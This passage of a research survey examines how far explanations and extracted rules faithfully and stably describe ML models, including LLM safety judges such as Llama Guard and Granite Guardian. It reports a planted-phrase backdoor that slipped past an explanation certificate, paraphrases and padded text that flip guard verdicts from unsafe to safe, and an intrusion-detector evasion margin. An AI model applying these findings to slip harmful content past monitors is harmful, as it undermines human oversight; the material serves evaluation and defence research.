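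They found such contradictions in all 12 combinations of model and data. Among pairs of anchors with different predictions, the share that could apply to the same input ranged from 0.25 percent, for a random forest on the reoffending data, to 9.38 percent, for logistic regression on the loan data. For a neural network on the income data, 597 anchors formed 3,212 contradictory pairs.

The model gives each input only one class, so wherever two anchors contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Both can still meet the precision threshold. In the loan example, a second anchor might be:

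IF debt > 15 AND income ≤ 65 THEN refuse.

Its precision is 98.1 percent, and the precision of "IF income > 60 THEN approve" is 96.9 percent. An applicant with an income of 62 and a debt of 18 satisfies both rules. The model refuses this applicant because it requires an income above 66.

The solver ruled out logically impossible inputs, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not unrealistic ones. Some of the contradictions may therefore affect no real person. On the loan data, logistic regression had the highest share of contradictions and almost the highest test accuracy, which does not fit Siala and colleagues' suggestion that better models have more consistent anchors.

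### Conformal bounds on disagreement

Conformal methods give a limit that a new input will stay within with a chosen probability. Suppose the model gives each applicant a probability of approval, and each rule gives the average of the model's probabilities for the cases it covered during extraction. The gap between the two numbers measures disagreement. To bound it,

1. fix the model and the rules;
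2. calculate the gap for n new inputs, called the calibration set;
3. sort the gaps and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 calibration applicants and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest gap. If that gap is 0.12, the bank can use 0.12 as a 90 percent limit for the next applicant. If all 100 applicants come from the same population, the new applicant's gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

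This works for any model and any rules, and it needs one model query per calibration input. The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 applicants, the true rate for a given set typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 points. The 90 percent is also an average over applicants, so the gap could exceed the limit for everyone in a small group.

Johansson and colleagues instead gave each rule its own range for fidelity, using a related method called Venn-Abers prediction. Its basic idea is easiest to see with one rule at a time. Suppose a rule covers k calibration inputs and the model agrees with it on m of them. The new input will be either another agreement or another disagreement, so the method calculates the rate both ways:

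m/(k + 1) to (m + 1)/(k + 1).

If the model agrees with a rule on all 49 inputs, the range for the rule's fidelity is 98 to 100 percent. If it agrees on 6 of 9, the range is wider, 60 to 70 percent, because there is less evidence. In Venn-Abers prediction, the data also determine which rules are pooled. Johansson and colleagues set aside a third of the training data for calibration, and their method handles only two classes. The ranges show which rules to distrust, but a rule with high fidelity can still have all its exceptions near one applicant.

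### Certifying the explanation separately

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that a model's explanations need guarantees of their own. Their main theorem rests on two models that are identical except that one gives a large weight to a feature that is zero throughout the test data. Both models make the same predictions on those data, so they score the same on accuracy and every other measure of predictions. In their demonstration, the accuracy of the model with the large weight fell from 0.82 to 0.41 when the feature became active.

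The construction also works against rule extraction. An extractor that queries the models only on the original records gets the same answers from both, so it returns the same rules with the same fidelity. An extractor could expose the difference by generating inputs in which the feature is not zero, so an auditor can sometimes find the problem without access to the model's internals. The theorem still holds because it assumes that the auditor sees only inputs from the original population.

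Shakhovska and colleagues propose a certificate with three conformal bounds: one on the model's predictions, one on how faithfully the explanation reflects the model, and one on how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If each bound fails with probability at most 1/30, all three hold at once with probability at least 90 percent, even if the failures are related.

The bounds require calibration inputs and later inputs to come from the same population, or from populations that differ in a limited and known way. This condition can fail within months, as the paper's own data show. A classifier trained to predict which Telegram messages about the war in Ukraine would be widely forwarded returned sets of classes meant to contain the right one 90 percent of the time. The sets contained it 93 percent of the time in January 2026 but only 82 percent by May. The paper reports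 these later figures as a diagnostic, not a guarantee.

A conformal bound on instability also covers only the changes that the evaluator tries, which may not include the worst one.

The main experiments do not test the proposal for separate bounds on fidelity and instability. They compare one list of feature weights for the whole model with a reference list. Instability S is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, and fidelity is defined as 1 − S, so the two are the same measurement. When the training set shrank from 4,000 messages to 300, S rose from 0.13 to 0.33. But a linear classifier's weights describe it exactly, whatever the size of its training set. The rise shows that retraining produced a different model, which is closer to a failure of repeatability than of fidelity.

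The experiment on deliberate manipulation is more relevant, but its result is weaker than the paper suggests. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in the training messages so that adding it to any message would make the classifier predict wide forwarding. The attack succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent without the planted training messages, and validation accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89. S rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but the certificate's limit was 0.20, so the manipulated model would still have passed. In a similar test on a language model, the explanations showed no sign of the attack, because the evaluators calculated them on messages without the phrase.

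### Proving that some features are enough

Formal explanations replace sampling with proof. An abductive explanation is a set of features that is enough to guarantee the model's class. For a set S, an input x and a radius r, the requirement is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within r of x that has the same values as x for all features in S.

The full set of features always meets this requirement, so researchers look for a minimal set, which would no longer meet it if any feature were removed. They may also look for the smallest set that meets it.

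For an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, the bank's model requires an income above 50, which leaves a margin of 10. If income may fall by r, the margin shrinks by r. If debt may also rise by r, the required income rises by 2r, and the margin shrinks by that much more. The proof only requires checking whether 3r is below 10.

| Radius r, in thousands | Features that must stay fixed |
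|---|---|
| Under 3⅓ | None |
| From 3⅓ to under 5 | Income or debt (either is enough) |
| From 5 to under 10 | Debt |
| 10 or more | Income and debt |

The explanation generally grows with the radius because more features can change the prediction. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* on heart-disease data with 13 features. When numerical features could change by up to 0.1 standard deviations, an explanation fixed 29.1 percent of the features on average, or about four. When numerical features could take any value in the range of the training data, it fixed 61.2 percent, or about eight, which is most of the patient's record.

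The guarantee also covers fewer inputs than it may seem to. With a radius of 4, fixing income is enough for the applicant above, but only at an income of exactly 60. The proof does not cover someone with an income of 59.9. A rule with ranges is more useful, and proofs can cover those too. For example, consider this rule:

IF income ≥ 60 AND debt ≤ 14 THEN approve.

In the worst case, an applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 14. The model requires an income above 58 at that debt, so it approves. The rule therefore matches the model's decision for every applicant it covers, who make up 28 percent of the population in the loan example.

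### How hard the proofs are to compute

The bank's model is easy to check because each feature contributes separately to the decision. For a neural network, the usual method starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a program called a verifier searches for an allowed change that alters the class. If it proves there is none, the feature stays free; otherwise it is fixed again. The features that remain fixed form a minimal set, but a different testing order can produce a different set.

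Checking a single set of features is NP-hard for neural networks in general, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore have time limits, which affect the explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) gives the example of a tumour classifier with nine features. The verifier proved that features 1 to 5 could vary without changing the class, then found that the class could change if feature 6 varied too. It ran out of time on feature 7, proved that feature 8 could also vary safely, and ran out of time again on feature 9. The explanation kept features 7 and 9 along with feature 6, although they may not have been needed. A faster computer could therefore produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

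On larger image classifiers, every feature in the explanation was there only because the verifier had run out of time. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, the standard method took about 45 minutes per image and fixed 248 of the 784 pixels on average, without finding a class-changing alteration for any of them. For a larger network and colour photographs, it took over seven hours per image.

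De Palma and colleagues suggest labelling such features as undecided and letting them vary in later steps. The verifier then has more ways to change the class, so it settles more cases. On the digits, it found class-changing alterations for 160 of 255 pixels and took about 10 minutes per image. Their algorithm also reuses work from one step to the next, which made computing standard explanations up to 16 times faster on small networks.

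Freeing several features at once would save time, but checking each feature separately does not show that this is safe. In the loan example with a radius of 4, the bank can free income or debt but not both. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on how much each feature can reduce the model's lead for its predicted class, and free a group only if the limits add up to less than that lead. The loan example uses the same sum, but the limits for a neural network may be too high, which can leave unnecessary features in the explanation. They used the method to explain a ResNet, a deep image classifier, which they describe as a first for this kind of explanation.

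Refaeli and colleagues make the smallest explanation easier to find by studying only networks whose output is a sum of terms, each depending on a few features. If every term uses a single feature, the number of verifier calls needed grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They prove that allowing even small groups of features to interact makes finding it as hard as it is for networks in general.

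The algorithm gets around this in two ways. If the interacting features form small, separate groups, it treats each group as a unit and still finds the smallest explanation. Otherwise, it uses a stricter test that assumes the worst feature value for each term separately, even when two terms share that feature. Suppose the two terms are −2 and 3 when a shared feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the class never changes. The stricter test adds the two values of −2 to get −4, so it fixes the feature unnecessarily.

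The heart-disease figures come from this stricter test, so smaller explanations may exist. But explanations from the one-at-a-time method, which uses the ordinary test, also grew, from 27.1 to 53.5 percent of features among the patients for whom it finished. At a radius of 0.1, that method took about 46 minutes per patient, while the new algorithm took about two minutes.

### Why a proved explanation can still change

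Even if the model's class is proven to stay the same, a neighbouring input may get a different explanation. One reason is that an input can have several minimal sets of features that guarantee its class. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, feature 1 alone is enough, and so are features 2 and 3 together.

In the loan example, suppose the radius is 4 and the algorithm always tries to free debt before income. If an applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 10, the algorithm can free debt but not both, so the explanation is income. At an income of 58, it can't free debt, because the model would refuse the applicant at a debt of 14. It frees income instead, and the explanation is debt. At an income of 63, it can free both, so the explanation is empty. The explanation therefore changes twice as income rises from 58 to 63, although the model uses the same formula and approves the applicant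 throughout.

All three explanations are correct. At an income of 60, both minimal sets have one feature, so choosing the smallest set would not decide between them. Trying income first would give debt as the explanation at incomes of both 58 and 60, but the explanation would still change before income reached 63.

A larger radius can reduce the number of changes. If income and debt can vary over their whole ranges, income alone is enough for everyone who earns above 70, and the explanation for every other approved applicant needs both features. The explanation then changes only once, at an income of 70, but it is longer for many people.

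### Proofs about the rules themselves

Proofs about the extracted rules are much easier than proofs about the model. If no two rules contradict each other, an input that satisfies a rule always gets that rule's class from the rule set. Siala and colleagues point out that some of the rule's conditions may be unnecessary. In the loan example, the second condition of rule 2, "IF income > 60 AND debt > 10 THEN approve", is redundant because rule 1 already approves everyone with an income above 60 and a debt of 10 or less.

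Siala and colleagues found at least one redundant condition of this kind in each of the 175 classification trees from a popular software library that they could analyse within an hour. On average, a third of the conditions in a tree were redundant when tested one at a time. Removing them can also make explanations more stable. For example, an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 11 stops satisfying rule 2 if debt falls by 1. Without the redundant condition, the applicant would stop satisfying the rule only if income fell by 10.

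When each condition compares one feature with a threshold, the distance to a changed decision is also easy to calculate. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, use this in a system that detects attacks on computer networks. It learns rules that describe normal traffic, each giving a range for several features, and flags any connection that satisfies none of them. For a flagged connection x, the distance to acceptance is

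η(x) = min over rules [max over features (distance from x to the rule's range)].

The maximum is the distance from x to one rule, and the minimum is the distance to the nearest rule. Fu and colleagues prove that x stays flagged if every feature changes by less than η(x), and that some change of exactly η(x) gets it accepted.

One of their example rules accepts connections with a mean packet length of 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets sent. Suppose a flagged connection has a mean length of 700 bytes and 25 packets, and this is the nearest rule. The connection is outside the rule's ranges by 90 bytes and 3 packets. If lengths run from 0 to 1,500 bytes and packet counts from 0 to 100, these gaps are 0.06 and 0.03 of the full scales, so η(x) is 0.06. To avoid detection, an attacker must change at least one feature by at least 6 percent of its scale. Reducing the mean length by 90 bytes and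 the count by 3 packets would be enough.

For an accepted connection, the formula gives the distance to the nearest end of any range in the rule that the connection satisfies. If the connection satisfies several rules, the formula uses the largest of these distances. A connection with 512 bytes and 14 packets is 5 packets from the nearest end, so it stays accepted under any change smaller than 0.05. The true distance to rejection may be larger, because a connection that leaves one rule may enter another, just as the loan applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 10 moves from one rule to another when debt rises.

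A decision tree avoids this problem because its leaves do not overlap and together cover every input. An input's exact margin is its distance to the nearest leaf that predicts another class, and calculating it takes far less computation than verifying a neural network.

These margins certify the rules, not their agreement with another model. In IDSForge the rules make the decisions, so there is no other model to disagree with. Rules extracted from a separate model are not guaranteed to agree with it. Fu and colleagues tested four explainers on an existing attack detector, and even the best one disagreed with the detector on 5 to 7 percent of connections.

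In the loan example, the rules refuse an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12, and their exact margin is 5. If income rises by 5.5 and debt falls by 5.5, the rules approve. The model still refuses, because both would have to change by more than 6⅓. The margin is correct for the rules, but it would mislead an applicant who wanted to know how far they were from getting a loan.

Proving agreement requires a proof about the model as well. Suppose the rules g and the model f give the same class at x, and neither changes its class anywhere within a distance r. Then for every x′ in that region,

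g(x′) = g(x) = f(x) = f(x′).

For an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 5, the rules' margin is 20 and the model's is 13⅓. The rules and the model therefore agree on every applicant whose income and debt each differ from these values by less than 13⅓ thousand. Proving this for a neural network takes one verifier call per input. The share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds is a lower bound on worst-case fidelity for that sample. The proof always fails near a boundary of the rules or the model, even where the two would change class together.

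## Do rules extracted from language models hold up when the text is reworded?

Margins and proofs of agreement depend on a measure of distance between inputs, and text has no natural measure. The number of words changed is a poor substitute, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers therefore usually test robustness by rewording a text and assuming that the right answer stays the same.

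A rule's conditions are also harder to check when they describe text. Checking whether an income is above 40 takes no judgement, but deciding whether a text "requests help with violence" does, and in practice a second language model often decides. Rewording the text can change the class the explained model assigns, the second model's answers about the conditions, or both. If the second model's answers change, the output of the rules can flip even though the rules and the text's meaning stay the same.

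Checking whether two texts mean the same thing usually requires a model too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. They used a small language model to write paraphrases and then remove those it classified as changing the meaning. When this filter was applied to sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted met the chosen cut-off for very similar meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score from Meta's guard model Llama Guard rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence lets authorized people in, so some change in the score may be right.

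Even allowing for bad paraphrases, the flip rates were high for responses rated unsafe. Half of the responses that Llama Guard had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe, and for IBM's Granite Guardian it was 60 percent. Of the responses that the two models had confidently rated safe, under 1 percent flipped. Rules that explain these models faithfully have to reproduce such flips, including the mistaken ones.

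### Measuring how much a text explanation has changed

Explanations of text often list the words that mattered most. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives an example in which a patient with a rash feels "really sick" and is "worried". Changing these words to "real sickly" and "alarmed" changes the explanation as follows:

- Before: rash, body, worried, really, sick, feeling, over.
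- After: body, rash, alarmed, feeling, sickly, over, real.

Four words are in both lists and ten are in at least one, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.40. No position has the same word in both lists, so a measure that compares the lists position by position gives 0. A measure that weights the top of the list more heavily and counts synonyms as partial matches gives 0.89.

A method can therefore look stable or unstable depending on the measure. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) replaced words in patients' descriptions of their symptoms with near-synonyms, searching for the replacements that would change LIME's explanations the most. The table shows how often this reduced the similarity between explanations to 50 percent, first counting only exact matches and then giving credit for synonyms.

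| Similarity measure | Exact matches only | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Position by position | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard overlap | 98% | 8% |
| Distance each word moved in the list | 92% | 0% |
| Overlap weighted heavily towards the top words | 24% | 24% |
| Overlap weighted more evenly down the list | 8% | 0% |

Each measure guided its own search, so the rows do not all describe the same altered texts. Still, LIME looks almost always unstable under Jaccard overlap and rarely unstable under the last measure. Giving credit for synonyms can also hide a real change, because Burger and colleagues estimated synonymity from word vectors, which often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together.

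### How GloVE extracts rules

GloVE, a method from IBM Research, produces rules whose conditions are concepts instead of individual words. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, used it to explain Granite Guardian and Llama Guard as judges of whether a text is harmful. The first three steps explain single decisions:

1. For each possible decision, a language model writes reasons in its favour and condenses them into short concepts.
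2. LIME finds the words in the text that pushed the judge towards each decision.
3. A language model checks whether those words support each concept, and the method drops any concept they do not support.

In one example, the judge wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation listed "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" as concepts supporting the decision, and "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry" as concepts against it.

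The check in step 3 matters because a plausible reason may have had no influence on the decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of options with four attributes each. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80 percent of new ones. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the most influential one in the formula only 61 percent of the time. In GloVE, the reasons also come from a separate model rather than from the judge.

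The remaining steps combine the local explanations into global rules:

4. GloVE groups concepts with similar meanings, keeping those for "harmful" and "harmless" apart.
5. A language model proposes several labels for each group. FactReasoner, a tool that estimates whether one statement follows from another, picks the label that follows from the most concepts, and GloVE merges those concepts under it.
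6. After several rounds of merging, each remaining concept becomes the main condition of a rule.

A rule might read "harmful IF weapon-making request DESPITE video game context". It applies only if the text contains the main concept and at least one of the concepts listed after DESPITE. If someone removes the reference to a game, the rule no longer applies, even though the request now looks more harmful, so another rule would have to cover the edited text.

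Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves the links between concepts for and against a decision. The proof does not guarantee that the rules agree with the judge, so they measured fidelity on seven data sets. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to important words.

| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
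|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE had higher average fidelity than GELPE for Granite Guardian (0.85 against 0.52), while GELPE was slightly ahead for Llama Guard (0.80 against 0.78). The highest scores are less impressive than they look, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests. If the judge labels nearly all of them harmful, a single rule that labels everything harmful would score just as well.

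The weakest result, a fidelity of 0.57 for Llama Guard on OpenAIMod, is below the 0.73 or more that a rule always answering "harmless" would achieve. Gajcin and colleagues also tested GloVE without FactReasoner on the same data. That version agreed with Llama Guard on 73 percent of texts but matched none of its "harmful" verdicts, so Llama Guard must have called at least 73 percent of the texts harmless.

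The rules did not help people predict the judge's decisions much either. In a study with 18 IBM employees, those who saw GloVE's rules predicted 60 percent of decisions correctly, and those who saw GELPE's predicted 58 percent. The difference was not significant, though participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful.

### What the rewording tests measured

Gajcin and colleagues took 100 texts from each of five data sets and had a language model reword them in three ways: adding unrelated text at the start and end, elaborating on the content, and substituting synonyms. They left out AgentHarm and SimpleSafetyTests because the language model too often refused to reword the harmful texts. They also introduced four kinds of typing error: missing spaces, extra punctuation, changed capitals and swapped words.

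For each change, Gajcin and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell for the judge and for the rules. The rules' accuracy never fell by more than 0.10, while Granite Guardian's fell by up to 0.29. They conclude that the rules are highly robust. But these results don't measure fidelity, because accuracy compares the rules' answers with the true labels rather than with the judge's answers.

The accuracy figures do give a minimum for how often the rules and the judge disagree. With two classes, whenever they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Only disagreements can therefore create a difference in accuracy:

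share of disagreements ≥ |judge's accuracy − rules' accuracy|.

On the original OpenAIMod texts, Granite Guardian was 0.01 more accurate than the extracted rules. Adding unrelated text lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 0.29 and raised the rules' accuracy by 0.04, leaving the rules 0.32 more accurate. The rules and Granite Guardian must therefore disagree on at least 32 percent of the altered texts, compared with 17 percent of the originals.

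The same calculation shows an increase in several other cases:

| Judge and data set | Change to the text | Judge's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Disagreement before | Minimum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, OpenAIMod | Unrelated text | −0.29 | +0.04 | 17% | 32% |
| Granite Guardian, OpenAIMod | Extra punctuation | +0.19 | −0.02 | 17% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian, HarmBench | Unrelated text | −0.18 | −0.01 | 2% | 16% |
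| Llama Guard, HarmBench | Synonyms | −0.17 | −0.06 | 3% | 16% |

In most of the remaining cases, the minimum is no higher than the original disagreement, so the accuracy figures do not show whether fidelity fell. Measuring fidelity directly on the perturbed inputs would show whether it did.

These minimums are uncertain because each test used only 100 texts. If the rules and the judge disagree on 17 percent of texts, the accuracy gap in a random sample of 100 could easily be 8 percentage points higher or lower than in the full data. The 32 percent figure could therefore be between about 24 and 40 percent.

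The paper also reports a second set of results for GloVE, in which the rules disagreed with Granite Guardian on 26 percent of the original OpenAIMod texts and the accuracy gap was 0.07. It is unclear whether the rules or Granite Guardian were more accurate, because another entry in the same table implies an accuracy above 1. If Granite Guardian was more accurate, disagreement after adding unrelated text is at least 26 percent, which doesn't show an increase. If the rules were more accurate, it is at least 40 percent. The HarmBench result for unrelated text is more secure, because disagreement in the second set rises from 7 percent to at least 10 percent in either case.

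The XSTest results probably reflect a calculation error rather than perfect robustness. Every change in accuracy is zero when the texts are reworded, for both judges and both sets of rules. The rules also have exactly the same accuracy as the judges on the original texts, even though their verdicts differ from the judges' in 26 and 40 percent of cases.

Rules that are steadier than the model they explain can therefore be less faithful to it. Padding harmful HarmBench requests with unrelated text made Granite Guardian miss about 18 more in every 100, and an auditor who relied on the rules extracted from it could overlook this serious weakness.

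### When the conditions are wrong but the verdict holds

More recent work separates errors in checking a rule's conditions from errors in the rule itself. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the conditions from the internal states of language models they had fine-tuned to classify text. Their method translates these states into words from the model's vocabulary and picks the 16 words whose presence best separates the predicted classes. The rule adds the weights of the words that are present to a constant, and the sign of the total decides the class.

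On six two-class tasks, these rules agreed with the model 88.8 percent of the time on average, ranging from 75.0 percent for sarcasm to 98.3 percent for spam. Rules based on words in the text averaged 71.7 percent. The names of the internal conditions can be misleading, because when a condition held, the word it was named after appeared in the text only about 10 percent of the time. For example, the condition "amazing" held for "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" because of "soooo".

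Gao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to predict the 16 conditions from the text alone. It got all 16 right for only 18 percent of texts and made an average of 3.7 errors per text. The rules still gave the same verdict 88 percent of the time, because many errors had little weight or pushed the total further from zero. For example, if the total is 2.0 and two errors shift it by −0.7 and −0.9, it is still positive at 0.4, so the verdict doesn't change.

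The size of the total therefore works as a margin, even without a measure of distance between texts. The verdict can't change unless the errors shift the total towards zero by at least that much. For 84 percent of texts, the errors were too small to change the verdict. The same calculation could show how close a rewording came to changing the verdict, but the main experiments deleted words instead of rewording them.

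Fidelity rose from 88.8 to 91.1 percent when the smaller model supplied the conditions. Training it to match the original model's verdicts as well raised fidelity to 93.3 percent, but made its predictions of the conditions less accurate. The rules therefore gave a less accurate account of the original model's internal state. A model that checks conditions can raise fidelity by making errors that happen to favour the original model's verdict.

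Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested condition checking with rules from written policies rather than rules extracted from a model. In their system, a language model fills in the facts of a case and a logic program applies the rules. They reworded each case in six ways, such as adding distractions or a frustrated tone. For airline baggage fees, the system's accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B was 100 percent before rewording and 98 percent after. When the same model applied the policy without the logic program, rewording lowered accuracy from 38 to 27 percent.

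The logic program gave no consistent advantage on workplace conduct, where the conditions require judgement. Across four language models, both approaches were 93 to 97 percent accurate and lost 1 to 3 percentage points after rewording. Harmfulness also requires judgement, so the baggage results may not apply to rules like GloVE's.

### Rewording the rule instead of the text

The wording of the rules also matters when a language model checks their conditions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language models a safety policy and asked whether an AI agent's actions complied with it (*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*). They also reworded the policy, and three people checked that each new version meant the same. Verdicts can change even when a model gets the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted the share that changed on reruns from the share that changed after rewording.

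Moving the policy's exceptions into a separate section at the front changed an extra 9.1 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and rearranging the sentences changed an extra 10.4 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, changed its verdicts no more often than on reruns, so this sensitivity may depend on which model checks the rules. GloVE chooses one label from several candidates each time it merges concepts. If the model checking the rule is sensitive to wording, a different but equivalent label could change which texts satisfy the rule.
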